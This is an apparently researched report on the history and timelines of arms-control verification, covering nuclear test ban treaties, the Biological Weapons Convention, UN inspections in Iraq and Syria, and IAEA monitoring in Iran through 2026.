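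There is no standard waiting period. Australia received the broader conclusion within about three years of bringing its protocol into force. Japan, which has a much larger nuclear industry, waited about four and a half years, until June 2004. Both waits are similar to the three to four years the IAEA estimated for North Korea, although that estimate assumed full cooperation from a government that had already given a false account.

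Other states have waited far longer. Morocco's protocol entered into force in 2011, but the IAEA first reached the broader conclusion for the country in its assessment for 2024. The EU noted that for 2025 the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with protocols. More than 25 years after the first protocol took effect, the IAEA could give this assurance for just over half of the states that had accepted one. The unfinished cases include states that adopted protocols recently as well as states where questions remain, so they don't show how long a typical evaluation takes.

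The IAEA also has to renew the conclusion every year. It again could not do so for Ukraine in 2025, because Russia's invasion had put some previously declared nuclear material beyond the reach of inspectors. The agency found no indication that anyone had misused the material.

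## Treaties signed before a method of checking was agreed

In some negotiations, governments have wanted to limit something that neither side had an accepted way to check. The North Korean case was different, because the IAEA already knew how to account for plutonium but North Korea was keeping its inspectors out. Governments without an accepted method can limit the agreement to what they can already monitor, or sign a broader one and settle the checking afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union tried both with nuclear tests. Their 1963 treaty left out underground explosions and entered into force 66 days after signature. Their 1974 treaty, which limited the size of underground explosions, took more than 16 years to enter into force.

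### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet and American governments disagreed from the start about whether a test ban needed inspectors. In 1956 Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, wrote to Dwight Eisenhower that other countries would record any nuclear explosion, so a ban needed no international controls. Eisenhower thought only the largest tests were certain to be detected. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, experts from eight countries met in Geneva in 1958 and designed a system of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They also wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors that could be either earthquakes or explosions. American underground tests then showed that the methods for telling the two apart worked less well than the experts had believed.

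The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years while they negotiated, without any agreed verification. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. That September John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere only, which would need no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and insisted on a complete ban.

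The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made both sides more eager to reach an agreement. Baker cites a retired diplomat and the economist Thomas Schelling, among others, who credit the crisis with starting serious nuclear negotiations. According to Kimball and Boese (2003) in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Nikita Khrushchev, by then the Soviet leader, wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that he would accept some inspections after all. He offered two or three a year. The United States had once wanted 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and by February 1963 it was asking for seven.

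An article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. No seismologist had calculated either one. If, to use an invented figure, 70 suspicious tremors occurred in the Soviet Union each year and inspectors chose among them at random, a single hidden test would have a 4 per cent chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer and a 10 per cent chance under the American one. Inspectors would choose better than that, but neither quota would have come close to guaranteeing detection. Agreeing on a number halfway between the two would not have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about the area inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams and which tremors justified a visit.

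When American and British negotiators reached Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of inspections and refused to allow even one. He thought inspectors would spy. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records that he would still accept "black boxes", meaning unmanned seismic stations. Averell Harriman, who led the American team, saw no point in arguing, and the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they finished in ten days.

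| Event | 1963 treaty | 1974 treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it restricts | All tests except those underground | Underground tests above 150 kilotons |
| Talks begin | 15 July 1963 | May 1974 |
| Signature | 5 August 1963 | 3 July 1974 |
| Parties start observing the limit | 10 October 1963 at the latest | 1976 |
| Entry into force | 10 October 1963 | 11 December 1990 |
| Days from signature to entry into force | 66 | 6,005 |

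### What the smaller ban achieved

The 1963 Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty moved quickly because both sides believed they could already detect tests in the three environments it covered. They had also been discussing a ban for eight years. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, after almost three weeks of debate.

Space was the hardest of the three environments to watch. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, remembered military officials arguing that the Soviet Union might test weapons behind the moon. The first two American Vela satellites, which carried detectors for the radiation from a nuclear explosion, went into orbit on 17 October, a week after the treaty entered into force. The verification lag was short because engineers had begun work on the detectors several years before diplomats agreed on a text.

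Another agreement after the Cuban crisis, the "hotline" agreement, needed no verification because each side could see for itself whether the line worked, and neither had to give up a weapon. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which carried its first test messages on 30 August, 71 days later. The two leaders' successors first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

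Because the test ban was narrowed, it did little to slow the development of weapons. Testing continued underground for three decades. Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising them a vigorous underground testing programme, and Kimball and Boese add that the end of visible fallout weakened public pressure for a complete ban. States that first ban only what they can verify may find it harder to agree on a broader ban later.

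### A treaty in five weeks

In March 1974 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to seek a ban on underground nuclear tests above a size to be settled later. Richard Nixon was due in Moscow that summer, and both governments wanted an agreement for him to sign. Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, recalls that he and the other American negotiators flew out for "a few days" of technical discussions but stayed five weeks and returned with a treaty. Scientists from both sides argued about seismology at the blackboard during formal meetings.

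The negotiators left the yield limit to the summit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, then insisted on at least 150, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor any of these limits about equally well, so verification did not determine the choice.

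The limit did not apply until 1976, which gave negotiators time to write a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for mining and excavation, and gave weapons designers time to finish their largest tests. The head of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory later testified that American tests just before the limit took effect had supplied the data for new missile warheads, and that he assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. The delay made later cheating less tempting only because both sides had already done much of what the treaty was meant to prevent.

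In 1976, with ratification in doubt, each government said it would observe the limit anyway, without the data exchange that was supposed to make the limit verifiable.

### How large was the explosion?

Any explosion near 150 kilotons is easy to detect from abroad, but its size is harder to measure. In the 1970s American analysts measured the first waves to reach distant stations and averaged them into a seismic magnitude. They then converted the magnitude into a yield with a formula of this kind:

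magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + correction for the test site

They had worked out *A* and *B* mainly from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is colder and absorbs less. Without the right correction, a Soviet test looked bigger than it was. American scientists had known about this problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

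After 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. Its scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that the yield estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. They chose the smaller correction to avoid missing a violation, but it made false accusations more likely. During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

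Officials also said that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or less, although some officials treated the uncertainty as if it let the Soviet Union safely test at 300. For a 200-kiloton test the chance was about one in five, and if the errors were independent, the chance that three such tests would all appear legal was less than one in 100. A single estimate slightly above the limit did not prove a violation, but a series of high ones would have been hard to explain as chance.

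Combining different kinds of seismic wave would also have reduced the random error. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. For example, three methods with a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. Combining methods does not reduce an error in the site correction, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. To fix that error, analysts needed the true yields of some past Soviet tests.

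The 1974 treaty required each side to hand over those yields, along with geological data, but only after ratification. American senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and the data that would have improved the measurements was not due until they ratified. The two governments exchanged the information in 1988.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed it. The study concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. Ifft is more cautious and writes that outsiders do not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, although experts eventually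 accepted that Britain's lower estimates of Soviet yields were more accurate than the American ones.

### Measuring yield at the test site

Ronald Reagan wanted a method called CORRTEX, which required the other side's experts to visit the test site. They would lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave would crush the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface would record how fast the cable shortened, and analysts could calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

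The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. It depended on precise placement, since a one-metre error in distance could change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. It also needed advance notice and the host's help, so it could not detect a secret test. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could be about as accurate if the two sides calibrated them with a few explosions of known yield.

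In September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate better verification for the 1974 treaty. Eleven months later they began the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. Each team used its own version of the cable method.

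In the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. That was above the legal limit, although American officials said the explosion had been clearly below it. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield. TASS had an obvious interest in the story, and the CORRTEX reading was within its claimed margin of error. Even so, the result did not support the claim that seismology was inadequate and CORRTEX was the solution. The US government would not release the figures for the Soviet test.

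The experiment was more useful as practice, because each side learned how to bring foreign staff and equipment to a secret site. Both were satisfied with the results. Negotiators finished new verification protocols in June 1990, according to FAS, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had already held its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so the Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992.

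### How much of the wait was about verification

Critics at the time blamed the treaty's troubles on signing it before verification was secure. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) presented the treaty as a warning against doing this. An article in Science, *Test ban compliance*, argued that distant seismic stations could not measure yields accurately enough.

Van der Vink and Paine think the main obstacle was political. Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban instead. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing, and a former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues valued CORRTEX because work on it would delay a complete ban. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but the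 United States backed out because of the technology export controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral, since van der Vink had directed the study for Congress and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which campaigned for a test ban. But the Russian geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko give a similar account in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (2018), describing unreliable monitoring as both a source of mistrust and a pretext for delay.

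Once both governments wanted to solve the verification problem, they needed a little over three years to test a method, write the rules and bring the treaty into force. Developing a technique cannot account for all of the other 13 years, because seismologists had known about the correction since before the treaty existed and the cable method dated from the mid-1970s. But uncertainty about yields gave opponents an argument that would have been much weaker if the two sides had exchanged yield data when they signed the treaty.

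### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk in six weeks

The fastest monitoring arrangement of the period came from an agreement between the NRDC, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, rather than from a treaty. On 28 May 1986 they agreed to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, a team from three American universities set up the first station, in Kazakhstan, on 9 July, 42 days after the agreement.

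The project needed no ratification, and its first instruments could stand on the surface, but it did need the Soviet government's permission. In a decision dated the same day as the first installation, the Soviet leadership endorsed the project and told ministries to help (*On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, 1986). Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to join him, so he had good reason to show he would accept monitoring.

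According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), all three Soviet sites had surface seismometers by that November, but manufacturers were still making the more sensitive instruments, which would sit in holes about 90 metres deep. The American half of the project was further behind. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near the Nevada test site unless they also watched a CORRTEX demonstration. The NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

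The project proved that the Soviet Union would let foreign scientists set up instruments near a secret weapons site, which many American officials had doubted. It also produced good data, with one station clearly recording a ten-tonne chemical explosion 255 kilometres away. By 1988 an American university consortium was arranging a larger network across the Soviet Union, building on the NRDC's work.

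The stations did not verify a nuclear test limit in 1986, because there were no Soviet tests to measure. A few stations near one site also could not show that a complete ban was verifiable everywhere. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which can reduce its low-frequency signal by a factor of up to 70. Hiding a five-kiloton test this way would take a cavity in salt at least 43 metres in radius, according to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a talk by an NRDC scientist. Smaller tests are easier to hide. Because the stations operated under a private agreement, the Soviet government could also have sent the scientists home without breaking a treaty.

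The Office of Technology Assessment suggested a compromise between narrowing a treaty and waiting for better methods. The two countries could start by limiting tests to ten kilotons, which they could already monitor, and build a monitoring network designed for one or two kilotons. They would lower the limit as they confirmed that the network worked. This would have restricted testing immediately while they gathered the evidence needed for a lower limit. Neither government adopted the plan.

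### The biological weapons treaty

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without agreeing on how to verify compliance, and they have still not agreed. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

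The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to send inspectors. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

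Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose defence research and commercial secrets. The technology made agreement harder to reach. War on the Rocks points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and that the building around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. More than fifty years after signature, the convention still has no standing verification system.

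### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

A treaty that required states to dismantle nuclear warheads would need a way to show that the object in a sealed container was a real warhead. Otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and keep the weapons. Radiation measurements detailed enough to show that a warhead is real can also reveal how it works.

The United States ran a trial in 1967 in which mock inspectors watched technicians take apart real and fake warheads. Closer access helped the inspectors identify the fakes but also exposed more classified information. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would take a full measurement inside a sealed box and show only a pass or a fail. The warhead's owner fears that such a box could leak secrets, while the inspector fears that somebody has rigged it to show a pass.

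In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method of checking warheads that never records their secret design. The host secretly loads a set of detectors with the reverse of the pattern neutrons would make after passing through a genuine warhead. Neutrons then pass through the object under inspection and add their own pattern. If the object is genuine, the two patterns combine into a uniform reading that reveals nothing about the design, whereas a fake leaves visible differences. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on a warhead already accepted as real and which to use on the object under inspection, so the host cannot load a false pattern without risking being caught. Researchers have tried the idea on arrangements of ordinary metal cubes, but no treaty uses it.

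A War on the Rocks article describes a similar problem in monitoring the computers that train AI. An inspector might need to confirm how much computing a company has done without learning how it builds its models. The article calls for monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information, but says that whether this would work against a determined state is still conjecture.

Nuclear negotiators have avoided the problem of confirming that warheads are genuine by limiting missiles and launchers, which inspectors can identify from the outside. Even New START, which counted warheads on deployed missiles, did not require either country to prove that a covered object was a genuine warhead or to dismantle the warheads it removed. Researchers have worked on methods of confirming warheads for almost sixty years, but states have not used any of them to verify a treaty.

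## Inspections begun within days or weeks in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Inspectors have sometimes started work within weeks of a political decision. In 1991 they began inspecting in Iraq 42 days after the UN Security Council set the terms for ending the Gulf War. In 2002, after four years away, they resumed 19 days after a new resolution. In Syria in 2013 they arrived 17 days after the United States and Russia agreed on a plan, and that winter an interim nuclear deal with Iran took effect 57 days after it was agreed. No legislature had to ratify a treaty first, and the inspectors mostly used existing methods. But inspectors took years to learn what Iraq and Syria had left out of their declarations.

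### Iraq after the Gulf War

On 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It offered Iraq a formal ceasefire only if it accepted all the terms, according to the United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections*. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres, and then accept long-term monitoring. It had 15 days to declare these weapons.

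The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and everything else to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat who had worked on the chemical weapons negotiations in Geneva, became its head on 15 April and started work nine days later. He had no inspectors of his own and borrowed specialists from governments. Most dates in the table come from the United Nations chronology *UNSCOM*.

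| Event | Date | Days from resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council sets the ceasefire terms | 3 April 1991 | 0 |
| Iraq accepts them | 6 April 1991 | 3 |
| Iraq's first declaration | 18 April 1991 | 15 |
| UNSCOM's legal rights in Iraq take effect | 14 May 1991 | 41 |
| First nuclear inspection begins | 15 May 1991 | 42 |
| First chemical inspection begins | 9 June 1991 | 67 |
| First missile inspection begins | 30 June 1991 | 88 |
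| First biological team at work | 2 August 1991 | 121 |
| Security Council approves long-term monitoring plans | 11 October 1991 | 191 |
| First biological baseline visits under those plans | 8 April 1994 | 1,101 |

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding decisions when it finds a threat to peace. No parliament had to approve the inspections. The inspectors still needed immunity from arrest and the right to move around Iraq, which the UN secured through an exchange of letters with the Iraqi foreign minister. The first nuclear inspection began the day after the letters took effect, so the inspectors were probably ready before their legal status was settled.

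The nuclear team could start first because the IAEA had been visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years. UNSCOM had to assemble its chemical, missile and biological teams from scratch, and the last of them started 11 weeks after the nuclear inspectors.

Iraq did not give the inspectors an honest declaration. It admitted to having some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, but said it had no biological weapons programme. In late June, inspectors tried to stop a convoy carrying undeclared nuclear equipment, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Inspectors had caught Iraq hiding something important less than three months after the resolution, so nuclear verification was working by the definition used for other regimes.

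Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors. On 5 July it promised a high-level UN mission immediate access to any site, but on 6 September it blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters. Later that month IAEA inspectors found a large collection of documents on Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set of documents, the Iraqis held the team in a car park for four days.

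Long-term monitoring took much longer to start than these first searches. The Council approved the plans for it in October 1991, but Iraq called them unlawful and said it was not ready to comply, according to the United Nations chronology. Iraq refused to accept them for more than two years, until November 1993. Baseline visits followed within months. A draft chronology by CBW Events records that a team of 21 visited 30 biological sites between 8 and 26 April 1994. In October 1994, three and a half years after the ceasefire resolution, UNSCOM told the Council that the monitoring system was provisionally operating.

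Even then the system had gaps. The UN Security Council did not approve a mechanism for monitoring Iraq's imports and exports until March 1996. Iraq denied having an offensive biological programme until the summer of 1995, and inspectors supervised the destruction of its main production plant, Al-Hakam, in May and June 1996, almost five years after the first biological team arrived. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN had expected disarmament to go smoothly and finish quickly.

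In the summer of 1991 Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons. UNSCOM spent the rest of the decade trying to work out from fragments and incomplete records how many there had been. These weapons became as hard to verify as any that Iraq might still be hiding.

### Trained inspectors waiting for access to Iraq

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, took charge in March 2000.

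UNMOVIC prepared for more than two and a half years without being able to enter Iraq. It recruited and trained inspectors, organised UNSCOM's archives, studied satellite images and drew up lists of sites to visit. Iraqi oil revenue held by the UN paid for this work, so UNMOVIC did not depend on yearly contributions from governments that might have lost interest.

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere immediately, including presidential palaces. Iraq accepted five days later. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, arrived in Baghdad with an advance team on 18 November, and inspections began on 27 November. By the time the inspectors left on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had made more than 700 visits to about 400 sites, some of which no inspector had seen before.

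The first inspection came 19 days after the resolution, but that figure understates the wait. Iraq had told the UN 72 days before the inspection, on 16 September 2002, that it would let inspectors return. The figure also leaves out the years of training beforehand. If the Council had created UNMOVIC only in November 2002, Blix would have needed months to recruit people and probably longer to teach them what UNSCOM already knew about Iraq.

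The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but they did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began supervising their destruction. In under four months, UNMOVIC collected useful evidence but did not have time to confirm Iraq's account of the weapons it said it had destroyed in 1991. Blix asked for some months more, but the United States and its allies were not willing to wait and invaded on 20 March. American searches after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

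### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened to respond with air strikes. On 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers announced a framework for removing Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

| Date | Event | Days from framework |
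| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 September 2013 | The United States and Russia announce the framework | 0 |
| 27 September 2013 | The OPCW and the Security Council approve the plan | 13 |
| 1 October 2013 | Inspectors arrive in Damascus | 17 |
| 6 October 2013 | Destruction of equipment begins | 22 |
| 27 October 2013 | Inspectors have visited 21 of 23 declared sites | 43 |
| 31 October 2013 | The OPCW announces that declared production and filling equipment is unusable | 47 |
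| 7 January 2014 | The first chemicals leave by sea | 115 |
| 23 June 2014 | The last declared chemicals for removal leave Syria | 282 |

The convention normally binds a new member 30 days after it joins, which for Syria was 14 October. Syria agreed to apply it provisionally before then, so inspectors could start work 13 days earlier. The OPCW's Executive Council also approved a much faster timetable than usual, and the Security Council made it binding in Resolution 2118. Syria had to submit its first list of weapons within a week of the framework, instead of the usual 30 days.

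By 2013 the OPCW had sixteen years of practice and a staff of trained inspectors. Some of its experts had been in Syria that August with a UN team investigating earlier allegations of chemical attacks. The UN provided security, vehicles and contacts with the warring sides. American engineers had started work early in 2013 on a transportable plant for neutralising chemical agents, before any government had agreed to use one. The plant later neutralised the most dangerous of Syria's chemicals at sea, aboard the American ship Cape Ray.

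Two of the declared sites were too dangerous to visit in October. At one, Syrian personnel filmed the buildings with a sealed camera that the inspectors had supplied. The footage was weaker evidence than a visit, but it let the OPCW check a site in a war zone without sending its own staff.

Workers made the equipment unusable quickly because they could cut up or smash the machines with ordinary tools and vehicles. Removing the chemicals required packing materials, armoured trucks, a safe road to the port of Latakia and ship operators willing to carry the cargo. The most dangerous chemicals were due to leave by the end of 2013 and nearly all the rest by 5 February 2014. The last shipment left four and a half months after the February deadline. Western governments accused Syria of stalling, while Syria blamed the fighting along the route.

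Despite these delays, about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left a country at war within ten months. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* argues that the process reduced international pressure on Syria but never established the full scale of its programme. Since 2014, the OPCW has opened 26 issues about errors and gaps in Syria's declaration, and only seven have been resolved.

Chemical attacks continued after the last declared chemicals left Syria. Almost three years later, in April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. By January 2026, according to Defence24, an OPCW team had identified the perpetrators of seven chemical attacks. The OPCW found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, and that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's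 rights in 2021.

The one-week deadline was probably not the main reason Syria's declaration was false. A rushed government could make mistakes, but the 19 issues that remain may involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions, which are hard to overlook. Bashar al-Assad's government also had more than a decade to correct the declaration and resolved very few of the discrepancies. With more time at the start, it would probably have prepared a false declaration more carefully. A longer deadline would also have left the declared chemicals in Syria for longer, where the army might have used them or an armed group might have captured them.

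### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW's search for chemical weapons. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons activity. By the Syrian government's count, OPCW teams had made eight deployments to 23 sites by early 2026. The OPCW had kept staff in the country continuously since November 2025.

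The first large discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several high-priority sites, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *OPCW* (2026) places the sites around Hama, Homs and Latakia, in areas that the former government had held during the war. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said the searches had turned up more than 70 munitions in total, as well as ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. In June Syria added another production facility to its declaration.

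In August the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014. The bombs were empty, so this was a small step compared with the removal of the chemicals twelve years earlier. In early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably been used to make or deliver chemical weapons. Syria's emergencies minister told the OPCW's annual conference that month that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. OPCW members had restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

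Despite cooperation, seventeen months passed between Assad's fall and the first large find, partly because some sites were mined or in dangerous areas and much of the old programme was secret even from the new government. UN officials expect the remaining work to be more complex than the removal in 2013 and 2014, when inspectors had a list of sites to visit; they now often have to work out where to look.

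### Two nuclear deals with Iran

The two nuclear deals with Iran built on an inspection system that was already decades old. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA entered into force on 15 May 1974, and by 2013 IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's uranium *enrichment* plants. These plants use fast-spinning machines called centrifuges to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent.

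On 24 November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent and dilute or convert its uranium enriched to 20 per cent, in return for limited sanctions relief. The deal gave IAEA inspectors daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which they had previously visited less often. It took effect on 20 January 2014, and the IAEA confirmed that day that Iran had taken the first steps.

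The deal was a political commitment, so nobody had to ratify it. Negotiators spent most of the 57 days settling how to carry it out and finished those talks on 12 January. The IAEA then needed only about a week because it already had cameras and seals in place, inspectors who knew the plants, and a verified record of how much uranium Iran had declared. Inspectors mainly had to visit more often and check some new limits.

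The same governments concluded a much broader agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. It took effect 186 days later, on 16 January 2016. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a deal in which Iran accepted limits and extensive IAEA monitoring in return for an end to economic sanctions. Before the sanctions ended, Iran had to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges, ship out most of its enriched uranium and disable the core of a reactor at Arak. This work and political reviews in Washington and Tehran took up most of the six months. The 186 days therefore measure how long it took Iran to comply and the IAEA to confirm it, rather than how long inspectors took to arrive.

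The interim deal stayed in force until the broader one replaced it, so monitoring continued throughout the negotiations and the six months that followed. A similar interim agreement could have prevented the gap in inspections between START I and New START.

Avoiding ratification also made the 2015 deal easier to leave. The United States withdrew in 2018 by presidential decision and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually exceeded them and ended the wider inspections under the Additional Protocol. Critics had argued from the start that Iran might be able to run a secret programme despite the extra monitoring.

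### Iran's inspectors since June 2025

The IAEA stopped all verification in Iran when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. These dates are in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

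On 9 September 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume at all declared facilities. By 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged ones, according to the IAEA (2025), but not to the bombed sites. According to a November IAEA report cited in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran responded by formally ending the agreement, 72 days after signing it.

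American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA suspended its work a second time. Its inspectors' next visit to an Iranian facility was to the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1–3 June. They had no access to any of Iran's other declared facilities.

Iran and the United States signed a new agreement that month, a 14-point memorandum that set out broad terms for ending the war and allowed 60 days for talks on harder questions. On 24 June Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit inspectors. Two days later Grossi insisted that the memorandum required inspections, according to Reuters' *Iran Deal Grants Access to Nuclear Inspectors, IAEA Chief Says* (2026). Iran maintained that key sites would stay closed until the two countries reached a final deal and the United States lifted sanctions.

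Grossi and Iran disagreed about when inspectors should be admitted. Grossi wanted them to establish what uranium Iran still had while the talks went on. Access was one of the few things Iran could still offer, and admitting inspectors early would have meant giving it up before receiving anything in return. The 2013 interim deal had solved a similar problem by exchanging a small amount of sanctions relief for extra monitoring at the start.

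By September Iran had still supplied no information about its declared facilities. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States published by the UK government, said the IAEA was fully prepared to resume work at short notice. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors visited Bushehr again but nowhere else.

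In November the IAEA proposed a gradual return. Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the bombed sites were still closed on 19 November. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). By then, more than five months after the June memorandum, nobody had checked the most important material.

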